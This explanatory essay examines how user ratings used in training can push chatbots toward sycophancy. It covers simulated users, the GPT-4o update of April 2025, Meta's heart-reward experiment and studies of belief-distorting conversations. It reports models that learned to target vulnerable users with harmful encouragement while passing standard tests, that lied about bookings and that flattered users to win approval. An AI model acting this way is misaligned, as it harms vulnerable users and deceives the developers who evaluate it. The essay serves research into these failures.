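In one version of the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from notes about their character and behaved well with everybody else. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Users' ratings are easier to exploit in this way than those of paid annotators, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about its user but usually has none about the annotator who will judge its answer.

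Two remedies worked poorly. When safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model scored better on the standard tests but still encouraged harmful habits. When another language model filtered out bad conversations, the chatbot could stop lying about bookings, but it began talking users out of booking anything.

The users in the experiment were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. The notes also made the vulnerable users unusually easy to spot, with labels such as "gullible". In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model could still learn to target them from subtler clues, though sometimes less reliably.

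### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model over April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

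The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

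But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each may have contributed. OpenAI does not estimate how much was due to users' ratings. Memory could well have played a part. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any new training.

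OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but people in a small user trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was badly suited to detecting flattery. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the chatbot. If flattery earns extra thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn them in the trial too, so the bias makes the new model look like an improvement. Similarly, showing users a recommender's predictions can make it look better than it is.

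OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This weighting would help if people tire of flattery or come to regret acting on it, but less if they keep enjoying it.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

An experiment at Meta shows more clearly what effect users' ratings can have on their own. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

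| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase is from about 1 per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The 9.7% increase has a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, and even that range understates the uncertainty because the calculation treats every message as independent, although the same user may give several hearts.

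The chatbot's increased use of "bye" shows how a selection effect can mislead an algorithm. People often give a heart when a pleasant conversation is ending, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The reward model could not separate the effect of the word from that of the occasion. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

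Otherwise, the main visible change was a more cheerful tone, a much milder effect than Williams and colleagues found. However, Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and an average over all users wouldn't reveal whether the model treated a few of them badly. The helpfulness score also predicts what paid annotators would prefer, so it doesn't measure whether users were better off.

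*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than usual. Validating what users already thought was the most common way these conversations risked distorting beliefs.

Users usually give advice a thumbs-up before they know how it turned out. For example, someone who asks for help with a message to an ex-partner may rate the draft before sending it. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent such messages and immediately regretted it. In these cases, the rating may accurately reflect how pleased the user was at the time but be a poor guide to the outcome.

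The study also shows that trends in thumbs data are hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, potentially harmful conversations became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New models came out at about that time, but people may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if chatbots make fewer simple errors, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the data.

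Neither this study nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues' reports how much weight its company gives to users' ratings in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers collect comparisons from more representative groups and rebalance the data to avoid rewarding agreement when users need correcting.

### When behaviour can reveal a hidden bias

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can be impossible for a developer to work out a user's bias by watching what the user does. In the paper's model, the user faces a bandit problem whose options, such as different sources of advice, either succeed or fail each time. The user chooses by Thompson sampling. The AI system sees the choices, but not the results or how the user perceives them.

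Suppose a user recognises every success but also mistakes 20% of failures for successes. Two options that actually succeed 50% and 70% of the time then seem to succeed 60% and 76% of the time. An unbiased user whose options did succeed 60% and 76% of the time would behave the same way, so a system can't tell the two users apart by observing them, however long it does so. This bias leaves the options in the right order, so it matters less to a system that only has to find the best option than to one that has to determine whether any option is good enough.

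Confirmation bias is more harmful. In the model, the more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. The user then has some chance of sticking with a worse option forever, so expected regret grows linearly. Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can reveal this bias, but leave open whether observation alone can.

The intervention makes the user's chosen option fail many times in a row. Suppose 18 of the user's first 20 tries went well. After 20 forced failures, an unbiased user has seen 18 successes in 40 tries and will probably switch if there is a decent alternative. A user who mistook all 20 failures for successes has counted 38 in 40 and will probably stay. A long enough run of failures distinguishes the two users almost perfectly, if the user was confident enough to begin with.

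The same test can fail when the bias doesn't depend on trust. If a user sometimes overlooks successes but always recognises failures, a run of forced failures looks the same to them as to an unbiased user.

Biechy and colleagues tested their theory in simulations and tried similar interactions with a small language model. Testing real people this way would be hard to justify, because a chatbot shouldn't give someone 20 pieces of bad medical advice to see whether they notice. Developers would need gentler interventions, such as offering randomly chosen users a second opinion and checking whether it changes their ratings.

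### Robots trained on eight people's ratings

Ratings can also work well as training data. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate recordings of simulated robots. In one task an arm had to reach a target, and in the other a one-legged robot had to hop. Participants gave 100 ratings per task and chose their own number of rating categories, which ranged from 4 to 12.

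In one study, robots trained with reward models built from each person's ratings did almost as well as robots trained on simulated ratings, which came directly from the task's true score. The method takes one recording from each rating category and trains the reward model to put them in the right order. It doesn't require a measure of how much better "good" is than "neutral", so people can use the scale in their own way.

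This is encouraging, but the study left out most of the things that bias ratings elsewhere. The researchers never pooled ratings from different people, so a harsh rater couldn't make one robot's movements look worse than another's. The recordings were fixed in advance, so the robots couldn't learn to please the raters. Participants could also see how well a robot moved, while chatbot users often can't tell whether an answer is true. Eight people are too few to show how often the method would fail.

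### Which recommender findings apply to chatbots

Unrepresentative ratings also affect AI models trained on human approval. Meta AI users rarely give hearts, and the hearts they do give cluster in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Developers could try to weight these ratings as recommender systems do, but that wouldn't correct ratings from people who are pleased with bad advice.

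Herding should matter less, because a chatbot normally doesn't show how other people rated an answer. A confident-sounding answer might still affect ratings much as a displayed prediction does, but these studies don't test that. They also don't show whether users are reluctant to give a chatbot a bad rating, as employers are with workers, though people who treat a chatbot as a friend might be.

How repeated flattery affects ratings is also an open question. Users may enjoy compliments in the first week and find them tiresome by the tenth, in which case a short trial would overstate how much they like a flattering model. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to a more or less flattering version for several months and comparing how their ratings change.

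Developers could also ask a random sample of users privately, a week later, whether an answer had helped. This would reach people who never leave ratings and give them time to see how the advice turned out. It would still miss some harms, because most of the people in *Who's in Charge?* who had acted on a distorted belief still held it afterwards and would probably have said the chatbot helped. For questions of fact, developers need to check the answers themselves.
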